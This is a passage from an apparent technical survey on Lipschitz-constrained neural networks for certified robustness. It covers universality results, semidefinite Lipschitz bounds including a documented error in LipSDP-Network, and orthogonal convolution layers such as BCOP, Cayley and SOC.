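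To see why, let g be the target and fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a member that agrees with g at both x and y. Near y, this member exceeds g by less than the tolerance. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the pointwise minimum of the corresponding members agrees with g at x and exceeds g by less than the tolerance everywhere. Repeating this for finitely many suitable choices of x and taking the pointwise maximum of the results gives a function that is within the tolerance of g everywhere.

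GroupSort networks have both properties. A linear function can match two points. Running two networks side by side and then applying MaxMin gives the larger and the smaller of their outputs. But combining networks this way can break the limit on the spectral norm. For example, stacking the one-entry matrices (1) and (1) gives a column with spectral norm √2.

The theorem therefore uses different norms. For inputs measured in ℓ2, each row of the first weight matrix has length at most 1. In every later matrix, the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. These limits keep each unit 1-Lipschitz as a function of the input, but they don't guarantee this for the layer as a whole. Under such limits, GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, for inputs measured in any ℓp norm. For several outputs, Anil and colleagues proved the result only when ℓ∞ measures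 both inputs and outputs. They left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms of at most 1 are universal, although their experiments had found no function that these networks failed to approximate. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also measures inputs in the Euclidean norm and uses the mixed norm that limits the length of each row.

*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) proves that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate every L-Lipschitz function with one output while being L-Lipschitz themselves. A simple example of such a network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, so ReLU itself does not cause the failure on |x|. The proof flattens the target slightly to leave room for errors in the slope, smooths it, and then approximates both its values and its derivatives.

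Eckstein's theorem restricts the Lipschitz constant of the whole network but not the norms of its weights. He calls this class of networks an idealised version of what practitioners use. The theorem provides no way to keep a network in the class during training, and checking membership afterwards is difficult because exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute. The loss of expressiveness comes from enforcing the bound one layer at a time.

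### Residual networks with ReLU

Residual layers make ReLU usable even with a bound on every layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x ↦ x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²,

which are 1-Lipschitz and underlie the convex potential layers described later. One such layer can compute MaxMin. Take τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2. The layer then adds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) to the first number and subtracts it from the second. For the pair (1, 4), it moves 3 from the second to the first and returns (4, 1). The earlier impossibility theorem does not apply, because the layer combines a ReLU with an unaltered copy of its input.

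Murari and colleagues used this to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded region. Brau and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that the residual term is enough for expressiveness in existing designs. That goes further than the proof, which leaves the norm of the first linear map unconstrained and requires only that the complete network be 1-Lipschitz. Existing designs limit that map's norm to 1, a case that Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover. They suggest leaving the map unconstrained and penalising steep slopes during training, but the certificate would be lost if a penalty were the only control.

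Their second theorem limits each layer to d + 3 units for d inputs, which is 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image, but sets no limit on depth. Any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many flat pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, each with slope at most 1. The network keeps a copy of the input, computes one linear function at a time, and uses the three extra units to track the current minimum and the largest minimum so far. The number of layers grows with the number of pieces, so the theorem does not guarantee a network of practical size.

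This construction also bounds each part of a layer separately, as Anil and colleagues did, so a whole layer may have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even though the network's output does not. The proof sets the trainable residual part to the identity and uses MaxMin as the only nonlinearity.

### Several outputs

A two-class classifier needs only one score, so the theorems for one output cover it. With more classes, the natural approach is to approximate each score with its own 1-Lipschitz network. Murari and colleagues proved that residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with c outputs this way, but the combined network may not be 1-Lipschitz. An appendix to *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods for high dimensional nonlinear parabolic partial differential equations* (2026) treats GroupSort networks similarly and bounds the combined network's ℓ2 Lipschitz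 constant by √c times the constant of each output, or about 3.2 times for ten classes.

If each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is at least m/2 for a margin m. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in all its outputs together, the certified radius is m/√2, about 41% larger.

Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that universal approximation for vector-valued functions is unknown in general. Anil and colleagues' result for the ℓ∞ norm is an exception. For the ℓ2 norm, no one has proved that jointly 1-Lipschitz networks with a bound enforced on each layer can approximate every jointly 1-Lipschitz function.

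## 2019: bounding a network with semidefinite programming

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its layers' norms is 2. That product would be exact if the absolute value replaced ReLU, because the same weights would then give |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, which has constant 2. ReLU and the absolute value are both 1-Lipschitz, so any bound computed only from the weights and the activation's Lipschitz constant is the same for both networks. A tighter bound must use the fact that ReLU never decreases.

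*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) used this fact in a method called LipSDP. It finds the bound by semidefinite programming, which minimises a linear function of some unknowns subject to matrix inequalities linear in those unknowns. Standard software can find the global minimum of such a problem in polynomial time.

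### Slope restriction as a quadratic constraint

An activation σ is slope-restricted if the straight line between any two points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify. For two inputs u and v, write a = u − v for the change in the input and s = σ(u) − σ(v) for the change in the output. Slope restriction means that s lies between 0 and a, which is equivalent to

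s(a − s) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. The absolute value function violates it. When its input goes from 0 to −1, a is −1 and s is 1, so the left-hand side is −2.

The idea comes from control theory. Kuang and colleagues trace slope restriction to the Lur'e problem of determining which nonlinear feedback rules keep a linear system stable. Control engineers replace the nonlinear component with a quadratic inequality that it satisfies. Anything they prove from the inequality then holds for every component that satisfies it.

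A layer with n activations satisfies n such constraints. Multiplying each by a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

sᵀT(a − s) ≥ 0,

where a and s are now vectors and T is the diagonal matrix of the weights, called a multiplier. The later condition WᵀW ⪯ T uses the same letter for a different matrix. In the residual layers built on that condition, T is twice the inverse of a multiplier, as Hu (2023) shows in *A Control Perspective on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks, Part II*, a set of lecture notes.

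### The matrix inequality and its proof

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁σ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. LipSDP looks for a number ρ and a multiplier T that satisfy

M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. If it finds them, f is √ρ-Lipschitz. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two inputs x and x′, and let d = x − x′. The biases cancel, so the inputs to the activations change by a = W₀d. If their outputs change by s, the network's output changes by W₁s.
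2. Stack d and s into one vector and multiply M by it on both sides. Because M ⪯ 0, this gives −ρ‖d‖² + 2sᵀTW₀d + ‖W₁s‖² − 2sᵀTs ≤ 0.
3. The two terms that contain T add up to 2sᵀT(a − s), which the quadratic constraint makes nonnegative.
4. Removing a nonnegative quantity from the left-hand side leaves the inequality true. Hence ‖W₁s‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖², or ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ √ρ · ‖x − x′‖.

The entries of M are linear in ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program. The resulting √ρ can replace L in the formula for the certified radius.

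For |x|, W₀ is the column (1, −1) and W₁ is the row (1, 1). With T = I and ρ = 1, M has the rows (−1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). This matrix equals −vvᵀ for v = (1, −1, 1), so uᵀMu = −(vᵀu)² ≤ 0 for every vector u. Therefore M ⪯ 0, and LipSDP gives a bound of exactly 1.

The resulting bound is never worse than the product of the norms. Setting T = ‖W₁‖₂²·I satisfies the inequality with √ρ = ‖W₀‖₂·‖W₁‖₂, so the product is one of the bounds the program minimises over. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives the corresponding choice for networks of any depth.

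LipSDP can still overestimate the true constant, partly because M does not contain the biases. For example, ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 1 if b is nonzero and 0 if b is zero, since the two terms cancel, but LipSDP gives 1 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU and tanh networks with one hidden layer in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the layer's width. In deeper networks, these overestimates can multiply.

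### Several layers and three versions

For a deeper network, Fazlyab and colleagues stacked the changes in all the hidden layers into one vector and wrote one large matrix inequality, which compares the network's output only with its input. As Hu explains, a middle layer may therefore stretch distances as long as the whole network stays within the bound.

The paper proposed three versions, which differ in the multipliers they allow. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, but it later turned out to be wrong.

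For the earlier pair of weight matrices, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) with a ReLU between them, the best bound from LipSDP-Layer is 2.125, about half the product bound of 4. LipSDP-Neuron gives the true value of 1 with T = diag(0.25, 4), because a separate weight for each neuron can compensate for the neurons' different scales.

### Tightness and running time

Fazlyab and colleagues first compared bounds for networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST to more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and than CPLip, an earlier method based on averaged operators. Its bounds were close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which the paper used as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

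The gap between the paper's bound and the product of the norms was much wider in deep networks. Kuang and colleagues cite the paper's plot for a 100-layer network with random weights as an example of the product being more than 10²⁰ times too large.

The table shows how long the two valid versions took on networks with one hidden layer, using a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
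|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| 2,000 | 200.9 s | 146.1 s |
| 3,000 | 734.6 s | 473.3 s |

LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long with six times as many units. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues avoided this growth by cutting the network into short pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the bounds. For a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, cut into pieces of five layers, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

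### The error in LipSDP-Network

The extra multipliers in LipSDP-Network rest on the observation that all neurons share the same activation function. The slope condition should then also hold between the input of neuron i and the input of neuron j, which suggested the constraint

(sᵢ − sⱼ)((aᵢ − aⱼ) − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This would be correct if a and s were the neurons' inputs and outputs for one image. In LipSDP they are the changes in those inputs and outputs between two images, and the change in a neuron's output also depends on where on the curve the neuron starts. The proof in the 2019 paper shifts the activation's graph to each neuron's starting point, but the neurons then no longer share one function.

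*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to the constraint with two ReLUs. The first ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while its output stays at 0. The second ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. Then a₁ − a₂ is 0.5 and s₁ − s₂ is −1, so the left-hand side is −1.5.

They also gave a network for which the method fails. It computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which is within 0.085 of cos x between −π/2 and π/2. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their notation, W₀ is the column (−1, −1) and W₁ is the row (−1, 1). The disputed set of multipliers includes the matrix T with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), for which TW₀ = 0 and W₁ᵀW₁ = T. M then consists only of the blocks −ρI and −T, so it satisfies M ⪯ 0 for every positive ρ. LipSDP-Network would therefore give an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant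 as close to zero as we like. In a classifier, this error would make the certified radii far too large.

Requiring T to be diagonal corrects the error. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already do this, so their results remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's values almost coincided with the lower bound and took this as a sign of accuracy. But these values can fall below the true constant, so they may be close to the lower bound without being valid upper bounds.

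The mistake spread to later work. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) split LipSDP's large inequality into an equivalent set of smaller ones and added an adjustable parameter to tighten the estimates. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), the bound is valid only when this parameter is zero. The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues still presents LipSDP with the set of multipliers from the incorrect lemma.

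### Training under the constraint

Pauli and colleagues also used the corrected inequality during training. They wanted to minimise the classification loss and the LipSDP bound together, but M contains products of T and the weights, so it is not linear in both at once. They therefore fixed T in advance, for example by running LipSDP on a network trained in the ordinary way, and rearranged the inequality to make it linear in the weights.

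Their algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers, keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Update the first copy by gradient descent on the classification loss, with a penalty for differing from the second copy.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for the second copy, minimising the Lipschitz bound while staying close to the first.
3. Adjust the penalty terms to bring the two copies together.

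A variant fixes the desired Lipschitz bound instead of minimising it. The second copy of the weights then satisfies the bound after every round, so its guarantee holds even if the algorithm stops early.

They tested the method that minimises the bound on MNIST, using a network with 50 hidden units and images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They compared it with other methods, including ordinary training and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights.

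| Training method | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| L2 regularisation | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Semidefinite programming | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The new method cut the bound to about an eleventh and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. An image would now need a margin of about 1.7, instead of about 19, for a certified radius of 36/255. But margins usually shrink along with the Lipschitz constant, and Pauli and colleagues tested robustness only with random noise, so the experiment does not show how much certified robust accuracy improved.

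Training took about 45 times as long as usual, even for this small network. Its weight matrices have about 10,300 entries, all of them unknowns in the semidefinite program. Pauli and colleagues note that the computation a solver needs generally grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. They report 111 seconds for the Lipschitz step, so at that rate of growth, a fully connected network with a million weights would need about three years for one such step.

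Even computing a bound after training is hard for image models. A convolutional layer with 64 channels has 65,536 outputs for a 32 × 32 image, so LipSDP-Neuron would need 65,536 weights for this layer alone. Storing a full matrix with that many rows and columns takes about 34 GB in double precision.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) returned to the same kind of alternating training. Its method still solves a semidefinite program in every round and is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. According to the paper, large networks may also need further approximation or decomposition. Other researchers removed the solver from training by building layers whose weights automatically satisfy such an inequality. Two examples from 2023 are the layers based on WᵀW ⪯ T and the Sandwich layer.

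### Layer-by-layer recursions

For networks that are already trained, Xu and Sivaranjani replaced the single large inequality with a calculation that passes through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it keeps a matrix P with the property that

ΔᵀPΔ ≤ ‖δ‖₂²,

where δ is the change in the network's input and Δ is the resulting change in the input to that layer. P therefore limits how far the layer's input can move in each direction, whereas a norm gives only one limit for all directions. The calculation runs as follows:

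1. Start with P = I, since δ and Δ are the same at the first layer.
2. For a hidden layer with weights W, choose a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries and replace P by 2Λ − ΛWP⁻¹WᵀΛ. The entries of Λ must be small enough to keep all the eigenvalues of the new P positive.
3. At the final linear layer, take the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WP⁻¹Wᵀ as the bound for the whole network.

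Step 2 follows from the quadratic constraint, with Λ as the multiplier. Xu and Sivaranjani proved that the large inequality holds exactly when this sequence of small ones does. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) includes a similar proof that splitting the inequality by layer does not loosen the bound. Any looseness comes from choosing the matrices Λ one after another instead of all together.

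Xu and Sivaranjani gave two ways to choose Λ. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program at each layer, taking the next layer's weights into account. ECLipsE-Fast uses the formula Λ = I/‖WP⁻¹Wᵀ‖₂ and needs no semidefinite solver. For the |x| network, the formula gives Λ = I/2 and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, which is between the product bound of 2 and LipSDP's exact value of 1.

For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each, the estimated computation is on the order of n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth would therefore multiply LipSDP's computation by 16 but only double that of the other two.

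In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth up to 100 layers, and their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP version on the networks that LipSDP could handle. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. ECLipsE was still too slow for wide networks, exceeding a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer.

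A different approach, used by LipDiff (2024), replaces the semidefinite solver with a first-order optimiser that can run on graphics processors. Xu and Sivaranjani, who developed a competing method, tested LipDiff on random networks rather than trained ones. It returned an estimate for every 50-layer network, but the estimates were 10,000 to a million times larger than the product of the norms.

Convolutions need their own treatment because writing them out as full matrices takes so much computation. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* describes a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across an image without borders. This gives smaller inequalities, but ignoring the borders of real images can loosen the bound. The paper also derives inequalities for pooling and residual layers, and for sorting activations such as GroupSort.

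Syed and Hu then improved the formula in ECLipsE-Fast by showing that multiplying its Λ by any number c between 0 and 2 also gives a valid bound. For the |x| network the bound becomes √(2/c), so c = 1.9 lowers it from 1.41 to about 1.03. The best c depends on the weights of later layers, so no single value suits every network. They also derived formulas that take less computation because they replace the largest singular value with sums of absolute values along the rows of a matrix. Since each formula gives a valid upper bound, a user can calculate several and keep the smallest.

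These methods reduced the computation needed for estimation but did not remove the trade-off between tightness and speed. In 2025, Syed and Hu still described applying LipSDP to very large networks as an open question, and said that semidefinite methods scale much less well than the product of the norms. Kuang and colleagues used ECLipsE to compute the semidefinite bound for their small MNIST network, and expected LipSDP to take several times longer.

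*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the recursion to bounds that hold only in a region around a given input. Each neuron can then have its own range of slopes. For example, a ReLU has slope 0 if its input stays negative throughout the region and slope 1 if its input stays positive. These ranges depend partly on the biases, which the global inequality leaves out. The paper proves that its results are strict upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant.

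## 2019–2022: layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Pauli and colleagues needed a semidefinite solver during training because an ordinary gradient step can give weights that violate the Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalisation avoids this by rescaling an unrestricted matrix. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers replaced the rescaling with functions that give tighter control over the weights.

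Let θ stand for the numbers that training adjusts, and let Φ be a fixed, differentiable function whose output is always a permitted weight matrix, such as an orthogonal one. The layer computes Φ(θ)x + b, and each training update has three steps:

1. Compute W = Φ(θ) and run the network with W.
2. Use the chain rule to carry the gradient of the loss back through Φ to θ.
3. Change θ by an ordinary gradient step.

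Every value of θ gives a permitted W, so no training step can break the bound. The drawback is that every update must also evaluate and differentiate Φ in every layer. After training, θ is fixed, so most of these methods can compute W once and store it, as Brau and colleagues note. A later alternative drops Φ and changes the optimiser so that W itself stays orthogonal.

### Björck iteration

For fully connected layers, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, used the iterative method that Anil and colleagues had paired with GroupSort. Its simplest version repeats the step

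W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

As Brau and colleagues point out, this is the Parseval step with β = ½. Parseval training took one very small step per update, whereas Li and colleagues took 20 full steps inside Φ.

Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975, 0.999 and 0.999999 over five steps. Very small singular values take longer to approach 1, since each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. To ensure that the iteration converges, Li and colleagues first divided the matrix by an estimate of its norm from ten rounds of power iteration.

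The certificate still holds if the iteration stops early. For any s between 0 and 2, |s(3 − s²)/2| ≤ 1, so an unfinished iteration leaves all singular values at or below 1, apart from rounding errors. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz, though it shrinks some gradients. Each step takes on the order of c³ operations for a c × c matrix.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution written out as a full matrix is far too large for 20 Björck steps at every update. The kernel is much smaller, but orthogonalising it does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, the kernel (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1 as a row vector, but convolving a one-dimensional, single-channel signal with it multiplies a constant signal by √2 and turns a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 into zero.

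Dividing this kernel by √2 makes the convolution 1-Lipschitz, but the convolution still maps the alternating signal to zero. Reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO) works this way, rearranging the kernel into a matrix, orthogonalising that matrix and dividing the result by the kernel's width (3 for a 3 × 3 kernel).

Dividing the kernel by the convolution's true norm is less wasteful, but it can also leave small singular values. Li and colleagues give an example in which training amounts to maximising 2a + b over matrices diag(a, b) of norm at most 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. If we alternate gradient steps with division by the norm, the matrix converges to diag(1, 0.5) instead, because each step adds twice as much to a as to b. In the networks they trained, both RKO and spectral normalisation pushed many singular values in a convolutional layer to 0.

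### Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation

Li and colleagues built orthogonal convolutions out of small pieces, in a method called block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP). Each piece uses a symmetric projector, a matrix P with P = Pᵀ = P². It keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest, which I − P keeps. If vᵢ is the vector of channel values at pixel i, a two-pixel convolution can output

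Pvᵢ + (I − P)vᵢ₊₁.

The two parts of the output at pixel i, Pvᵢ and (I − P)vᵢ₊₁, are perpendicular, so the squared length of that output is ‖Pvᵢ‖² + ‖(I − P)vᵢ₊₁‖². The sum over all pixels, with the first pixel following the last, equals the squared length of the input. If there are two channels and P keeps only the first, the convolution leaves the first channel in place and shifts the second by one pixel.

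The full method builds a k × k kernel as follows:

1. Orthogonalise an unrestricted matrix by Björck iteration. The result, H, mixes the channels at each pixel separately.
2. Orthogonalise a second unrestricted matrix R, with half as many columns as there are channels, and form the projector P = RRᵀ. Form another projector, Q, in the same way.
3. Combine the kernel so far with a vertical two-pixel convolution made from P and a horizontal one made from Q. This makes the kernel one pixel taller and one pixel wider.
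4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kernel has size k × k.

BCOP takes 2k − 1 orthogonalisations, on the order of c³ operations in total, whatever the image size. On one graphics processor, a training step took 0.138 seconds with BCOP, 0.120 with RKO, 0.113 with spectral normalisation and 0.041 with unconstrained convolutions.

The projectors have half of full rank because orthogonal convolutions form disconnected sets. With one channel and a kernel of two pixels, the only orthogonal kernels are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent moves continuously, so it can't get from one to another. In general, one-dimensional kernels of length K with n channels form 2(K − 1)n + 2 separate sets, and 2 × 2 kernels form at least 2(n + 1)². The sets differ partly in the ranks of their projectors, which are whole numbers and can't change gradually. Li and colleagues proved that with twice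 as many channels, projectors of half rank can reproduce every convolution that this construction allows. Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters, and the construction still can't represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

Singla and Feizi (2021) objected in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* that BCOP has no bound on how far its kernels are from exact orthogonality. Inexact orthogonality affects the gradient but hardly affects the certificate. If Björck iteration stops early, the eigenvalues of P lie between 0 and 1 instead of being exactly 0 or 1. Along each eigenvector of P, the output is then a weighted average of the values at two neighbouring pixels, and averaging cannot increase the signal's norm.

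On CIFAR-10, a BCOP network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers reached a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a CRA of 58.3% at ε = 36/255. The same architecture with spectral normalisation reached 67.5% and 53.6%, and a fully connected network with about twice as many parameters reached 62.6% and 50.0%. The best network from an earlier method, which trained networks against a robustness bound from convex optimisation, had reached 61.2% and 52.0%. To check that the convolutions were learning, Li and colleagues froze them at their initial values and trained only the fully connected layers. Clean accuracy fell to 47.7% and CRA to 27.5%.

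### Padding and downsampling

At the edge of an image, a convolution needs values from outside the image. Ordinary networks usually pad with zeros, but BCOP uses circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite edge. Li and colleagues proved that with zero padding, an orthogonal convolution can only have a kernel of size 1.

A one-dimensional kernel consists of matrices A₋ₖ, …, A₀, …, Aₖ, one for each position. In an orthogonal convolution, wherever the kernel is placed, the products AᵢAᵢᵀ for the positions that fall inside the image must add up to I. In the middle of the image, the sum includes every matrix. At one edge it includes only A₀ to Aₖ, and at the other only A₋ₖ to A₀. Adding the two edge sums and subtracting the middle one gives A₀A₀ᵀ = I. Since the middle sum is also I, all the other matrices must be zero.

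Circular padding treats the left and right edges of an image as adjacent, which has no visual meaning. Trockman and Kolter expected this to have little effect on accuracy when the subjects are mostly near the centre (*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, 2021).

Ordinary networks also shrink the image between layers by skipping pixels, which discards information. Both papers instead used invertible downsampling, which turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels of a single pixel. This only rearranges the numbers, so the length of the vector they form doesn't change.

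### The Cayley transform in the Fourier domain

Circular padding has a mathematical advantage that Trockman and Kolter exploited. A circular convolution treats every position alike, so it acts on each spatial frequency separately, as in Szegedy and colleagues' calculation of layer norms. For c channels and an n × n image, the convolution is equivalent to three steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of each channel.
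2. At each of the n² frequencies, multiply the vector of c channel values by a c × c matrix that depends on the kernel.
3. Transform back.

With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of the small matrices is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. For an n × n image with c channels, where n = 32 and c = 64, 1,024 matrices with 64 rows each replace one matrix with 65,536 rows. Inverting the small matrices requires on the order of n²c³ operations, about a million times fewer than inverting the large one.

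Trockman and Kolter made each small matrix unitary with the Cayley transform. For an ordinary real matrix B, it works as follows. The matrix A = B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary numbers iμ, so I + A has eigenvalues 1 + iμ. None of these is zero, so the inverse always exists. Transposing Q exchanges A and −A, which gives

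QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

because I + A and I − A commute. At each frequency, the same formula applies with the conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. The result is exactly orthogonal apart from rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with the eigenvalue −1. Each eigenvalue of Q has the form (1 − iμ)/(1 + iμ) for some real μ, which approaches −1 as μ grows but never reaches it. Multiplying Q by a diagonal matrix of signs would produce the missing matrices, but gradient descent cannot learn the signs. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and found no improvement.

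If a layer has more output than input channels, its small matrices are tall instead of square. Trockman and Kolter then split B into a square top part U and a remainder V, and set A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV. The top of the new matrix is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ and the bottom is −2V(I + A)⁻¹. With one input and two outputs, this gives the column ((1 − v²)/(1 + v²), −2v/(1 + v²)), which has length 1 for every v. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) lists the same formula as one way to construct orthogonal matrices. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every length, so it is only 1-Lipschitz.

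The inverse of a convolution with a small kernel generally has a kernel as large as the image. As Brau and colleagues explain, applying such a kernel directly would take too much computation, so the Cayley layer performs Fourier transforms even after training. BCOP's computation doesn't depend on image size in this way, but it requires many orthogonalisations. The Cayley layer took from half as long to four times as long as BCOP, depending on the architecture.

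On Li and colleagues' larger architecture, the Cayley layer reached 75.3% clean accuracy and 59.2% CRA at 36/255. The network still classified 65.1% of the images correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 59.2% and 65.1%. In the same tests, BCOP reached 75.1% and 58.3%, and RKO 74.5% and 57.5%. BCOP's clean accuracy was 3 points higher than in Li and colleagues' experiments, which is more than any difference between the three layers here, so the training procedure mattered at least as much as the choice among these layers.

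Trockman and Kolter were surprised by how similar the best methods were. They suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality, at least in networks as shallow as theirs. Tripling the width and using 5 × 5 kernels raised CRA to 61.1% for the Cayley layer and 60.6% for BCOP.

### The exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel

Singla and Feizi also started from skew-symmetric matrices, but used the exponential

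exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

When A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), and exp(−A)exp(A) = I, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −t) and (t, 0) is a rotation by t radians. The Cayley transform of the same matrix is a rotation by 2·arctan(t) in the opposite direction. Since 2·arctan(t) never reaches π, the Cayley transform cannot produce the half turn that the exponential produces at t = π.

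The layer, called skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), needs a kernel whose convolution matrix is skew-symmetric. Flipping a kernel of odd size in every spatial direction and exchanging its input and output channels transposes that matrix. Subtracting the resulting kernel from the original therefore gives a skew-symmetric one. With one channel, (1, 2, 5) minus (5, 2, 1) is (−4, 0, 4), which computes four times the difference between a pixel's two neighbours. Singla and Feizi proved that every skew-symmetric kernel has this form.

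The layer computes the series without forming the full matrix J. It convolves the input with the kernel repeatedly, divides the result of the i-th convolution by i!, and adds these results to the input. Stopping after k terms causes an error of at most ‖J‖₂ᵏ/k!. With 12 terms and a norm of at most 1.8, the error is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. Even if this error raised the Lipschitz constant of each of 40 layers by the full amount, the network's Lipschitz constant would be below 1.0001.

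The layer first normalises the kernel to keep the norm of J small. Singla and Feizi proved that a skew-symmetric matrix with norm at most π can produce any orthogonal matrix that a larger one can. The layer's limit of 1.8 is below π, so a single layer can rotate a vector by at most about 103 degrees. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the smaller matrix is a convolution with an equally small kernel.

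SOC works with zero padding, although Li and colleagues had proved that zero-padded orthogonal convolutions must have kernels of size 1. Their proof covers a single convolution with one kernel, but SOC pads the image again before every convolution in the series, so the whole operation acts differently near the edges than in the middle.

In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, SOC had 2.8 points higher clean accuracy and 3.9 points higher CRA than BCOP, and took 55% less time to train. Singla and Feizi reported that SOC improved both accuracies by at least 10% in networks of 30 or more layers. BCOP is also meant to preserve the gradient, so gradient attenuation alone does not explain why it did so much worse in deep networks.

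Once trained, SOC is slower than the other layers. Brau and colleagues note that it recomputes the series for each input and cannot store a finished kernel. Araujo and colleagues say each SOC layer uses 6 to 12 convolutions.

### Layer-wise orthogonal training

*LOT* (2022), short for layer-wise orthogonal training, returned to the Fourier domain with the formula

Q = θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2).

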